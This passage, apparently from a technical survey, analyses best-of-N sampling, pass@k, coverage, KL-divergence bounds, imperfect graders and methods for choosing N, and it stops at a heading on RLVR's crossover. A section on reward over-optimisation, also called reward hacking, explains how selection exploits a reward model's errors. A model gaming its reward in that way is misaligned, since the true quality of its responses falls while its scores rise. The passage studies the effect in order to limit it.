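Each method, including the ordinary sampling used as the baseline, needs settings tuned for the k being compared. The tuning should use different prompts from the final test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several noisy results overstates true performance on average. If ten settings have the same true pass@k and their measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1.2 points, the highest measurement will be about 1.8 points too high on average.

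The score used to pick the best response tends to overstate its quality. If 100 responses are equally good and a judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 2.5 points too high. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, remove this bias by collecting several independent scores for each response. With three scores, they choose a winner by the average of two and evaluate it by the third, then repeat with each score held out in turn and average the results. This estimates the quality of responses selected using two scores, not three. The method doesn't correct for a judge's consistent preferences, such as a preference for long responses, so the final evaluation should use a different grader or human judges.

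Which method has the higher pass@k can depend on k, so it is useful to compare methods over a range of values. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a way of making ten responses differ in diffusion models, which generate text by a different process from the token-by-token one described here. It gives three samplers the same budget of 2,560 model evaluations and reports pass@k for k from 1 to 10. The new method overtakes the paper's self-consistency baseline by k = 2, and its lead then grows.

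## The limit the base model sets when selection is perfect

Selection can return only a response that is already among the candidates, however the system generates them. If the grader never errs, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N, which depends only on N and the base model's success probability for each prompt.

### How many samples it takes

On a prompt with success probability p, all n samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one good response, this must be no more than 0.05, which requires

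$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log 20}{-\log(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

All logarithms in this section are natural, and log 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Success probability | Average draws to first success | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

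Raising the chance of at least one good response from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more samples, but if p, the probability that a single response is good, is ten times lower, reaching the same chance takes about ten times as many. At one cent per response, a 95% chance costs about $30 when p is one in a thousand and $30,000 when p is one in a million.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N fails on at most C/N of a set of prompts, where C is the average of 1/p over the set. Suppose half the prompts have a success probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.001. C is then 505, so 10,100 samples per prompt guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%, although about 2,300 would be enough. The bound is much looser when a few prompts are extremely hard, and a single prompt with p = 0 makes C infinite, even if the model does well on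 all the others.

Without a rule such as top-p, almost every response is possible, so the limit comes from the number of samples someone can draw. If every token always had a probability of at least one in a billion, any particular 100-token answer would have a probability of at least 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, but nobody could draw enough samples to find an answer with a probability that low. Even ordinary responses are individually rare. A 500-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. The success probability can still be high because it is the total over all the good responses, and there may be a great many.

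### Best-of-N can multiply a probability by at most N

Take any set S of responses, and let q be the probability that one sample from the base model falls in S. Best-of-N can return a member of S only if at least one of the N samples is in S. Therefore

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns a member of } S)\;\le\;1-(1-q)^N\;\le\;Nq.$$

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being a certain kind of response, best-of-N with N = 1,000 returns that kind at most 0.1% of the time.

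The proof doesn't depend on the grader, so the bound applies to bad responses as well as good ones. If a kind of harmful response has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample from the base model, best-of-1,000 returns it with probability at most one in a thousand, however badly the grader misjudges quality.

Only the highest-scoring responses gain close to the full factor of N. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probabilities when no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, because it returns y when no sample scores higher and at least one sample is y. If y itself is rare, this is about N·F(y)^(N−1) times its original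 probability. With N = 1,000, only the top 0.7% of responses become more likely. A response at the 99.9th percentile becomes about 370 times more likely, while one at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely.

### How far best-of-N moves the distribution

Researchers usually measure how far a method moves a model from its starting point by the KL divergence. For best-of-N, this is the average, over the responses it returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-N makes each response than the base model does. Since no response becomes more than N times as likely, the KL divergence is at most log N. The tighter bound is

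$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N\,\|\,\text{base})\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Suppose that scores never tie and that each response is rare. Let u be the share of base-model responses that score below the one returned. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, u has density Nu^(N−1), and the average of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the base model is the average of log(Nu^(N−1)), which is log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

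Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though several earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The KL divergence can then never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. But if no response has a probability above one in a billion and no two responses have the same score, their results imply that the true KL divergence for N = 1,000 is within 0.002 nats of the formula.

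*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to graders that give many responses the same score. A verifier is an extreme case because it gives only two scores. If a system breaks ties at random, best-of-N can at most restrict the base model to its good responses, which makes each of them 1/p times as likely. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log(1/p), however many samples the system draws. With p = 0.2, this limit is 1.6 nats.

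Mroueh also proves that the KL divergence limits the gain in average reward. If rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2·KL). For N = 1,000, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and the actual gain for normally distributed rewards is 3.2. The limit applies to any method, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it without moving the model further from the base model.

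Best-of-N needs many samples to move a model's responses far from the base model's, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true quality of the responses began to fall.

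### The coverage profile

A few very hard prompts can dominate the average of 1/p. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues avoid this with the coverage profile, which counts how much of a target distribution the model covers badly, without measuring how badly. If π is the target and π̂ the model, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr\left[\hat\pi(y\mid x)\le \pi(y\mid x)/N\right],$$

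where x is a randomly chosen prompt and y is a response drawn from the target.

Suppose the target is the base model restricted to its good responses. If the base model's success probability on a prompt is p, each good response is 1/p times as likely under the target as under the base model. Cov_N is therefore the share of prompts with p ≤ 1/N. On the benchmark with Beta(0.5, 1) difficulty described earlier, this share is 10% at N = 100 and 1% at N = 10,000. The base model left 8.8% of prompts unsolved after 100 attempts and 0.89% after 10,000.

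Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N's error tracks the coverage profile in general. If Cov_M is at most one half and rewards are between 0 and 1, best-of-N with at least 2M log(1/ε) samples achieves an average reward within Cov_M + ε of the target's. For example, if Cov_100 is 5% and ε is 1%, 922 samples bring best-of-N to within 6 percentage points of the target's success rate.

Rejection sampling explains why. This procedure excludes responses that are more than M times as likely under the target distribution π as under the model π̂, and accepts each other sample y from the model with probability π(y)/(Mπ̂(y)). The accepted samples follow the target distribution restricted to the responses that weren't excluded, and the procedure accepts roughly one sample in M. With a few times M samples, it will almost certainly accept at least one. Best-of-N does at least as well, because it returns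 the best of all the samples.

Conversely, for any model and target, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. In this task, the only good responses are those that the target is at least 2N times as likely to produce as the model is. On any prompt, the model's chance of producing a good response is therefore at most 1/(2N) of the target's. Best-of-N multiplies that chance by at most N, so it succeeds at most half as often as the target.

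This is a worst case, and a real task may be much easier. A model that always reaches the right answer, but in different words from the target, still has a poor coverage profile. For tasks where the reasoning doesn't matter, Chen and colleagues suggest an alternative profile that compares only the probabilities of final answers.

Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for real training text, because the text's probability under the process that produced it is unknown. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pass@k at a large k as a substitute.

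### Why the pretraining loss is a poor guide

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the training text. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant that depends only on the data. This divergence averages over responses from the data, whereas the one for best-of-N averaged over responses from the improved policy.

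A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. For N greater than e (about 2.72), Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the target's probabilities and the model's. If many responses had a log-ratio above log N, the average would be large. Some log-ratios are negative and lower the average, and dividing N by e allows for this.

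The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, but it implies very large budgets. With a KL divergence of 2 nats, it guarantees that Cov_N is at most 34% at N = 1,000. Lowering that guarantee to 10% requires an N of about 1.3 billion, and 5% requires about 6 × 10¹⁷. Longer responses increase the required N further, because the KL divergence of a whole response adds up the differences at every token.

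The KL divergence can also be infinite when coverage is good, as Chen and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 1% of the time, and a model estimates this probability by the frequency of heads in 100 flips. There is a 37% chance that no flip lands heads. In that case, the model's estimate is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model misses only an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, so Cov_N is 1% at every N.

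Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the path length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. In 5% of the graphs, half the layers offered a choice of two nodes, and the rule for choosing was too hard for the model to learn. Longer paths required more guesses on these graphs, which raised the KL divergence, but the graphs were still only 5% of the data.

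### Why next-token prediction still gives good coverage

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* concerns the model that gives the training data the highest likelihood. With high probability and up to constant factors, its coverage profile satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\lesssim\;\frac{A}{\log N}+B.$$

Both A and B measure the variety of models that training could have chosen, divided by the number of training examples. A counts models as different even if their probabilities differ only slightly. B ignores differences in log-probability smaller than a constant times log N, so it is usually much smaller for rich classes of models. Neither term grows directly with response length, unlike the corresponding bounds on KL divergence.

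The proof depends on how the logarithmic loss penalizes badly covered examples. When the model makes a training response at least N times less likely than the true distribution does, its log-likelihood on that response is lower by at least log N. If this happens on a share Cov_N of the examples, they lower the model's average log-likelihood by at least Cov_N × log N. The chosen model must still fit the training data at least as well as the true distribution does, so it has to make up the difference by fitting chance patterns in other examples. With enough data, it can gain little that way, so Cov_N must be small.

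Real training only approximates the maximum-likelihood model. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can worsen with response length for a simplified linear model trained by gradient descent in one pass over the data. Adjusting each step for the size of its gradient removes this dependence, as does a decoding method that makes a small update to the model after each generated token and resets the model for the next response.

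### When more training worsens coverage

In another graph experiment, coverage first improved and then worsened during fine-tuning, while the KL divergence improved throughout. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. The data followed one rule for choosing the path in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Which rule applied depended on a feature of the graph that was too complicated for the model to learn.

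A simplified calculation shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart. An early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) follows each rule half the time, and a later one follows the common rule 90% of the time.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the data | 0.69 | 0.33 |
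| Cov_4 (lower is better) | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The later checkpoint is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the early one is better for someone who can check ten, because it still often follows the rare rule. In the experiment itself, KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but the coverage profile predicted it better when N was large.

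Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints when the true probabilities are unknown. It compares every pair of checkpoints on examples held out from training. A checkpoint's score against another is the share of examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The tournament picks the checkpoint whose highest score against any other is lowest.

On the rare graphs, the early checkpoint in the table gives the correct path a probability of 0.5 and the later one gives it 0.1. The ratio is 5, which is above N = 4, so the later checkpoint's score is 10%. On the common graphs, the later checkpoint gives 0.9 and the early one gives 0.5. That ratio is only 1.8, so the early checkpoint's score is zero. The tournament picks the early checkpoint, while cross-entropy would favour the later one. In the graph experiment, the tournament also found checkpoints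 with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result. If the tournament uses N = 100, the chosen checkpoint's Cov_1,000 is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the best checkpoint's Cov_10, the number 0.1, and a term that shrinks with more held-out examples. The chosen checkpoint may therefore need many more samples than the best one to do equally well.

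### What the theory assumes

*The Coverage Principle* assumes that the training data contain good responses to the task reasonably often, because otherwise covering the data well is of little use. If a tenth of the data's responses to each prompt are correct and the model covers the data with an error of ε, the error on the task is guaranteed to be at most about 10ε. If only one response in a thousand is correct, this bound rises to about 1,000ε and is useful only if the model covers the data almost perfectly.

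The main theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails and maximum likelihood may select a model with imperfect coverage over one that covers the data completely. The tournament doesn't need the assumption, but it can only select from the checkpoints it is given.

The theory also makes the simplifying assumptions that pretraining text comes divided into prompts and responses, and that later prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts. It establishes that best-of-N needs coverage, but not how much coverage reinforcement learning needs.

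### What this means for selection-based alignment

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and the model already does so in 5% of its responses to questions it can't answer. With a perfect grader, 59 samples give a 95% chance of finding such a response. The developer can collect 1,000 examples from about 20,000 samples. Training on them could make the behaviour common in single responses. If the model admitted ignorance only once in a million responses, collecting 1,000 examples would take about a billion samples.

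Selection can therefore make good behaviour frequent if the base model already produces it sometimes, but finding behaviour that the model almost never produces would take too many samples to be practical. An imperfect grader makes the results worse. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove that the best achievable result then depends on both the reward model's error and the coverage coefficient.

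A behaviour that is rare under one prompt may be common under another. Asking the model to say when it is unsure might do more than drawing a million samples without that request. Methods that search within a response or build on earlier attempts also change the distribution they sample from, so the limits calculated for independent whole responses don't apply to them in the same way.

Training in several rounds can raise the probability of a good response by more than a factor of N. If a developer trained a model to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, then applied best-of-10 to the trained model, the result would match best-of-100 from the original. But this saves no samples on a single prompt with a one-in-a-million success probability and a right-or-wrong verifier. The first good response would take about 100,000 batches of ten to appear, and until then the verifier would mark every response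 wrong, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

Training on many prompts can do better, because what a model learns on easier prompts may help it on harder ones. Malladi and colleagues note that, before this happens, the model's initial success probability on a prompt determines how much it can learn from that prompt. A developer who wants a rare behaviour on hard prompts therefore needs related prompts on which the model already shows that behaviour fairly often, or examples from another source, such as human writers or a stronger model.

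## What is lost when the grader is imperfect

An imperfect grader can pick a bad response even when a good one is available. The success rate of best-of-N is then the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{returns a good response})=P(\text{one is present})\times P(\text{returns it}\mid\text{one is present}).$$

The chance of selecting a good response is the product of two factors: coverage, which is the chance that a good response is present, and the chance that the grader picks a good response when one is present. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to divide computing resources, calls the second factor conditional selection accuracy and recommends measuring both factors and their product. Drawing more responses raises coverage but often lowers selection accuracy, because each extra bad response is another chance for the grader to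 make a mistake.

### A grader that passes 2% of bad responses

Suppose one response in 100 is good, and the grader passes all the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 good ones and 198 bad ones pass. A response picked at random from those that pass is therefore good only about a third of the time, however many responses the system draws.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula. If the grader passes a share τ of good responses and a share f of bad ones, a single response passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the success rate with N responses is

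$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one response passes, and the fraction is the chance that a passing response is good. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches the fraction, which it cannot exceed. The table compares the grader described above with a stricter one that passes half of the good responses but just 0.1% of the bad ones.

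| Responses drawn | Coverage | Success with the lenient grader | Success with the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% | 37.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 83.3% |

With ten responses, the lenient grader does better because it never rejects a good response and there are few bad ones for it to accept. With a thousand responses, the strict grader does far better, so a developer who can adjust the pass mark should raise it as N grows. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) studies this trade-off between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and shows that the trade-off and the generator's coverage together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy.

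The ceiling is also lower on harder prompts. With the lenient grader, it is 85% when one response in ten is good and 5% when one in a thousand is. Drawing many samples helps most on hard prompts, where a response that passes is least likely to be good.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of the same response are not independent. If they were, checking each response twice would let through only 0.04% of bad responses and raise the ceiling in the example from 34% to 96%. But if half of the bad responses that pass one check contain a mistake the grader always misses, the ceiling can't rise above 50%, however many times the grader checks.

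### Why majority voting misses rare correct answers

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer without a verifier: majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On 128 MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. About 20 more problems had a correct answer among the samples, but the method answered only about one more correctly. Its conditional selection accuracy, the share of problems with a correct sample that it answered correctly, fell from 49% to 42%.

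Majority voting over many responses usually fails when a model gives some wrong answer more often than the correct one. Suppose 5% of its responses to a problem give the correct answer and 10% give one particular wrong answer. Among 1,000 responses, about 50 will be correct and about 100 will give that wrong answer, so the vote will almost never pick the correct one. This is worse than choosing a single response at random, which would be correct 5% of the time.

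A vote can pick the correct answer even when that answer is rare, as long as each wrong answer is rarer. If the correct answer had a probability of 5% and no wrong answer had more than 1%, a vote over 1,000 responses would easily find it. Voting can also make up for a weak grader. With 1,000 responses in the earlier example, about 10 good ones and 20 bad ones pass. A vote among those 30 picks the correct answer if the bad ones all give different answers, but not if they all give the same wrong answer.

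### How far better graders have closed the gap

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 reward models and language-model judges into a single grader called Weaver. Weaver converts their scores into pass-or-fail verdicts and discards the least reliable graders. It then estimates the accuracy of each remaining grader from how often they agree with one another, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. The estimate assumes that the graders make mistakes independently and needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions.

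The test used 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage at 100 responses | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between the accuracy of the first response and coverage, while majority voting closed 16%. Averaging ten reward models barely helped, so most of Weaver's gain came from knowing which graders were reliable.

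Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where a grader only has to choose among a few answers. On a set of harder olympiad-style problems, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver had trouble because so few of the responses were correct. They also tried fitting a separate version of Weaver to each group of questions with a similar share of correct responses. A user without the answers can't sort questions this way, so they couldn't get any gain from it in practice.

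Progress on long agent tasks has been slower. A language-model judge usually gives each attempt a single whole-number score. With such scores, 27% of comparisons between attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, ended in a tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. They repeated this eight times for each of three criteria, then ran a tournament among the attempts.

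With five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, the method raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Coverage was 92.1%, so the method closed 38% of the gap between accuracy and coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, it raised accuracy from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%. Coverage was 84.4%, so it closed 25% of the gap. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than GPT-5.5, and a stronger judge might do better. Repeating each judgment more times probably wouldn't help much. Going from 1 to 16 repetitions raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly only from 74.7% to 77.5%, and Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to errors that recur on the harder examples.

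Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them, but someone has to write the tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) examines what happens when a model writes its own tests. The paper samples up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and selects one with CodeT, an existing method that uses the results of model-written tests. It also calculates how well a perfect selection rule could do with the same test results.

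| Benchmark | CodeT | Best possible use of the same tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

A better selection rule could gain between 4 and 8 points. The rest of the gap, almost 19 points on BigCodeBench, exists because the tests don't separate correct programs from incorrect ones, and only better tests could close it. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among the 500, so no selection rule could have prevented most of the failures there.

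### Reward over-optimisation

Extra samples eventually stopped helping in the example with the lenient grader, but they can make the results worse when a reward model gives graded scores. Suppose 10% of responses are good and get high scores, but one response in a thousand is bad and gets an even higher score. The success rate of best-of-N peaks at 95% with about 44 responses, then falls to 37% at 1,000 and almost zero at 10,000, because larger samples nearly always contain one of the overrated responses. This decline in true quality as the score keeps rising is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

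*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper states a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as N increases, which would make the best N easy to search for. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, but not in general. Suppose the good responses are those in the top 10% by score, except for those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001%. Best-of-N then succeeds 93% of the time with 30 responses, but its success rate falls to about 10% with 10,000 and rises again to almost 100% with a million.

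### What no selection method can avoid

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues ask how much a given amount of grader error must cost. They measure the error by the average squared difference between the reward model's score r̂ and the true reward r* on responses from the base model:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^\star(y))^2\right].$$

The other quantity is the coverage coefficient C, which is large when the base model rarely gives the responses that some better policy gives. As before, C is 1/p if that policy is the base model restricted to its good responses.

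A reward model can have a small average error on the base model's responses and still be badly wrong about the rare ones that a better policy would often give. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much worse the error can get:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left|\hat r(y)-r^\star(y)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that an error of this order is sometimes unavoidable. For any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a task on which the method's average reward is at least ¼√(Cε²) below that of the better policy. Unlimited samples don't help, because the method has only the reward model's scores and no way to identify which of them are wrong.

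Suppose p is 1%, so C is 100, and the grader passes all good responses and 0.1% of bad ones. Then ε² is about 0.001, and the lower bound is about 8 percentage points. Picking at random from the responses that pass falls 9 points short of always giving a good response, so it is already close to the bound.

### The best N for best-of-N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

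$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The term that falls with N reflects the risk that the sample contains nothing as good as the better policy's responses. The term that rises with N is the loss from over-optimisation. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the grader's average error on the responses best-of-N returns is then at most √(Nε²).

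If we treat the logarithm as a constant and absorb it into C, the sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 159 responses, and the two terms are 0.06 and 0.13. At N = 1,000, they are 0.01 and 0.32. The bound leaves out constants, so these figures show how the best N changes but can't be used to choose N. If the reward model's error were a tenth as large, for example, the best N would be about 4.6 times as large and the bound about 4.6 times smaller.

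At the best N, the bound is proportional to (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1, while √(Cε²), the order of the unavoidable loss, is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues show that the difference is real, because on some tasks best-of-N loses an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) whatever N is. The loss arises because raising N finds better responses but also gives the reward model's errors more influence.

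On some tasks this weakness disappears. If no response is more than C∞ times as likely under the better policy as under the base model, best-of-N with about C∞ log(1/ε) samples loses roughly √(C∞ε²). When every response is either right or wrong and the better policy is the base model restricted to its right responses, the largest and average likelihood ratios are both 1/p, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

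### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues also designed an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two roles of N. A setting β controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores, and N only determines how much computation it may use. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these responses is 1. This expression is the weight of a response. It is zero below the cutoff and rises in a straight line above it.
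3. Draw new responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the algorithm accepts none of N responses, return one more random draw.

Suppose the base model's responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, the maximum possible score is 1, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 1/3, and the acceptance probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The algorithm returns a response scoring 0.8 about 58% of the time, while best-of-N with many samples nearly always does. With β = 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and the algorithm can accept only responses scoring 0.8.

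The weight of a response limits how much more likely the algorithm can make it, so a rare response with a mistakenly high score stays rare. With β = 0.2 in this example, even a response with a perfect score becomes at most about 3.3 times as likely, whether N is a hundred or a million.

The best β is ε/√C. With this choice, the algorithm's shortfall is at most a constant times √(Cε²), the same order as the unavoidable loss, and achieving this takes roughly √C/ε samples. Increasing N further can't reduce performance below the guarantee, though performance can still decline if it started above it. In practice, nobody knows C or ε exactly, so a developer has to tune β by experiment.

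Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. With OASST, a small reward model, best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to single responses from the base model, Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
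|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The algorithm prevented the harm done by the weakest reward model, but made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the algorithm, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They point out that all three benchmarks have right-or-wrong answers, where their theory predicts best-of-N can do well.

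### When the goal is to win comparisons

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average reward is the wrong measure for tasks such as dialogue and creative writing. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses and evaluate the results by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen response to one from a comparison model. If we measure the grader's error as the share of pairs it orders wrongly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

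The conclusions differ because rare responses with extreme true rewards can change the average reward a lot but hardly change the win rate. However, a win rate counts a dangerous response and a slightly clumsy one as the same loss, so average reward is the better measure when rare failures do serious harm.

Over-optimisation remains possible for win rate when N is too large. As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top 1/M by score. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, the system picks randomly among the 100 highest-scoring responses. The part of their bound that comes from grader error depends on M and not on N, so drawing more samples does not increase it, but a developer still has to choose M.

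### Choosing N from logged data

A developer can't tell from the reward model's scores alone when N is too large, because the highest score keeps rising as N grows. The developer also needs some measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the best N, but it requires the true reward of every response sampled for tuning.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs only one true reward per prompt. For example, a company might have a log of prompts, the single response each user received, and the user's rating. The method estimates what the average rating would have been with best-of-N, without showing users new responses.

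Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N makes a rare response about N·F^(N−1) times as likely, where F is the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. With N = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a response at the 90th percentile and 0.06 for one at the median. Drawing and scoring more responses to the same prompt gives an estimate of F, and the same draws can be used for every N under consideration.

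Averaging the ratings with these weights estimates the quality of best-of-N, but the estimate is noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore start with a model's predictions of how best-of-N's choices would be rated, then use the weighted log to correct for errors in those predictions. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, but good predictions make it more precise.

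They give two rules for choosing N. Value Maximization picks the N with the highest estimated quality. For each N, Safe Improvement calculates a lower confidence limit on the gain over a single response, then picks the N with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it keeps N = 1. With enough data, the chance that Safe Improvement does worse than a single response is at most the error rate chosen for the limits, such as 5%.

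In tests on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, accuracy for three language models peaked and then fell as the number of samples N grew, while the reward model's score for the selected response kept rising. With one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, always using N = 256 often lowered accuracy. The Safe Improvement and Value Maximization rules both did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices.

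The estimates become imprecise when N is large, because almost all the weight falls on the few logged responses with very high scores. At N = 256, the weights are so uneven that, without the predictions, 1,300 logged prompts give only about as much precision as ten equally weighted ones. In a simulation, the 95% confidence interval at N = 256 was nearly nine times as wide as at N = 8.

The method also chooses a single N for all prompts, although the bound for best-of-N implies that the best N for each prompt depends on the base model's coverage and the grader's error on that prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest that future work could use the same logs to learn a separate N for each prompt.

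## Whether trained models solve fewer problems than their base models

Best-of-N draws and grades N responses every time someone uses it. RLVR instead uses the grader during training, so that a single response is more often right. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether this training reduces coverage.

The argument began when Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. This pattern is called the crossover.

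### The crossover

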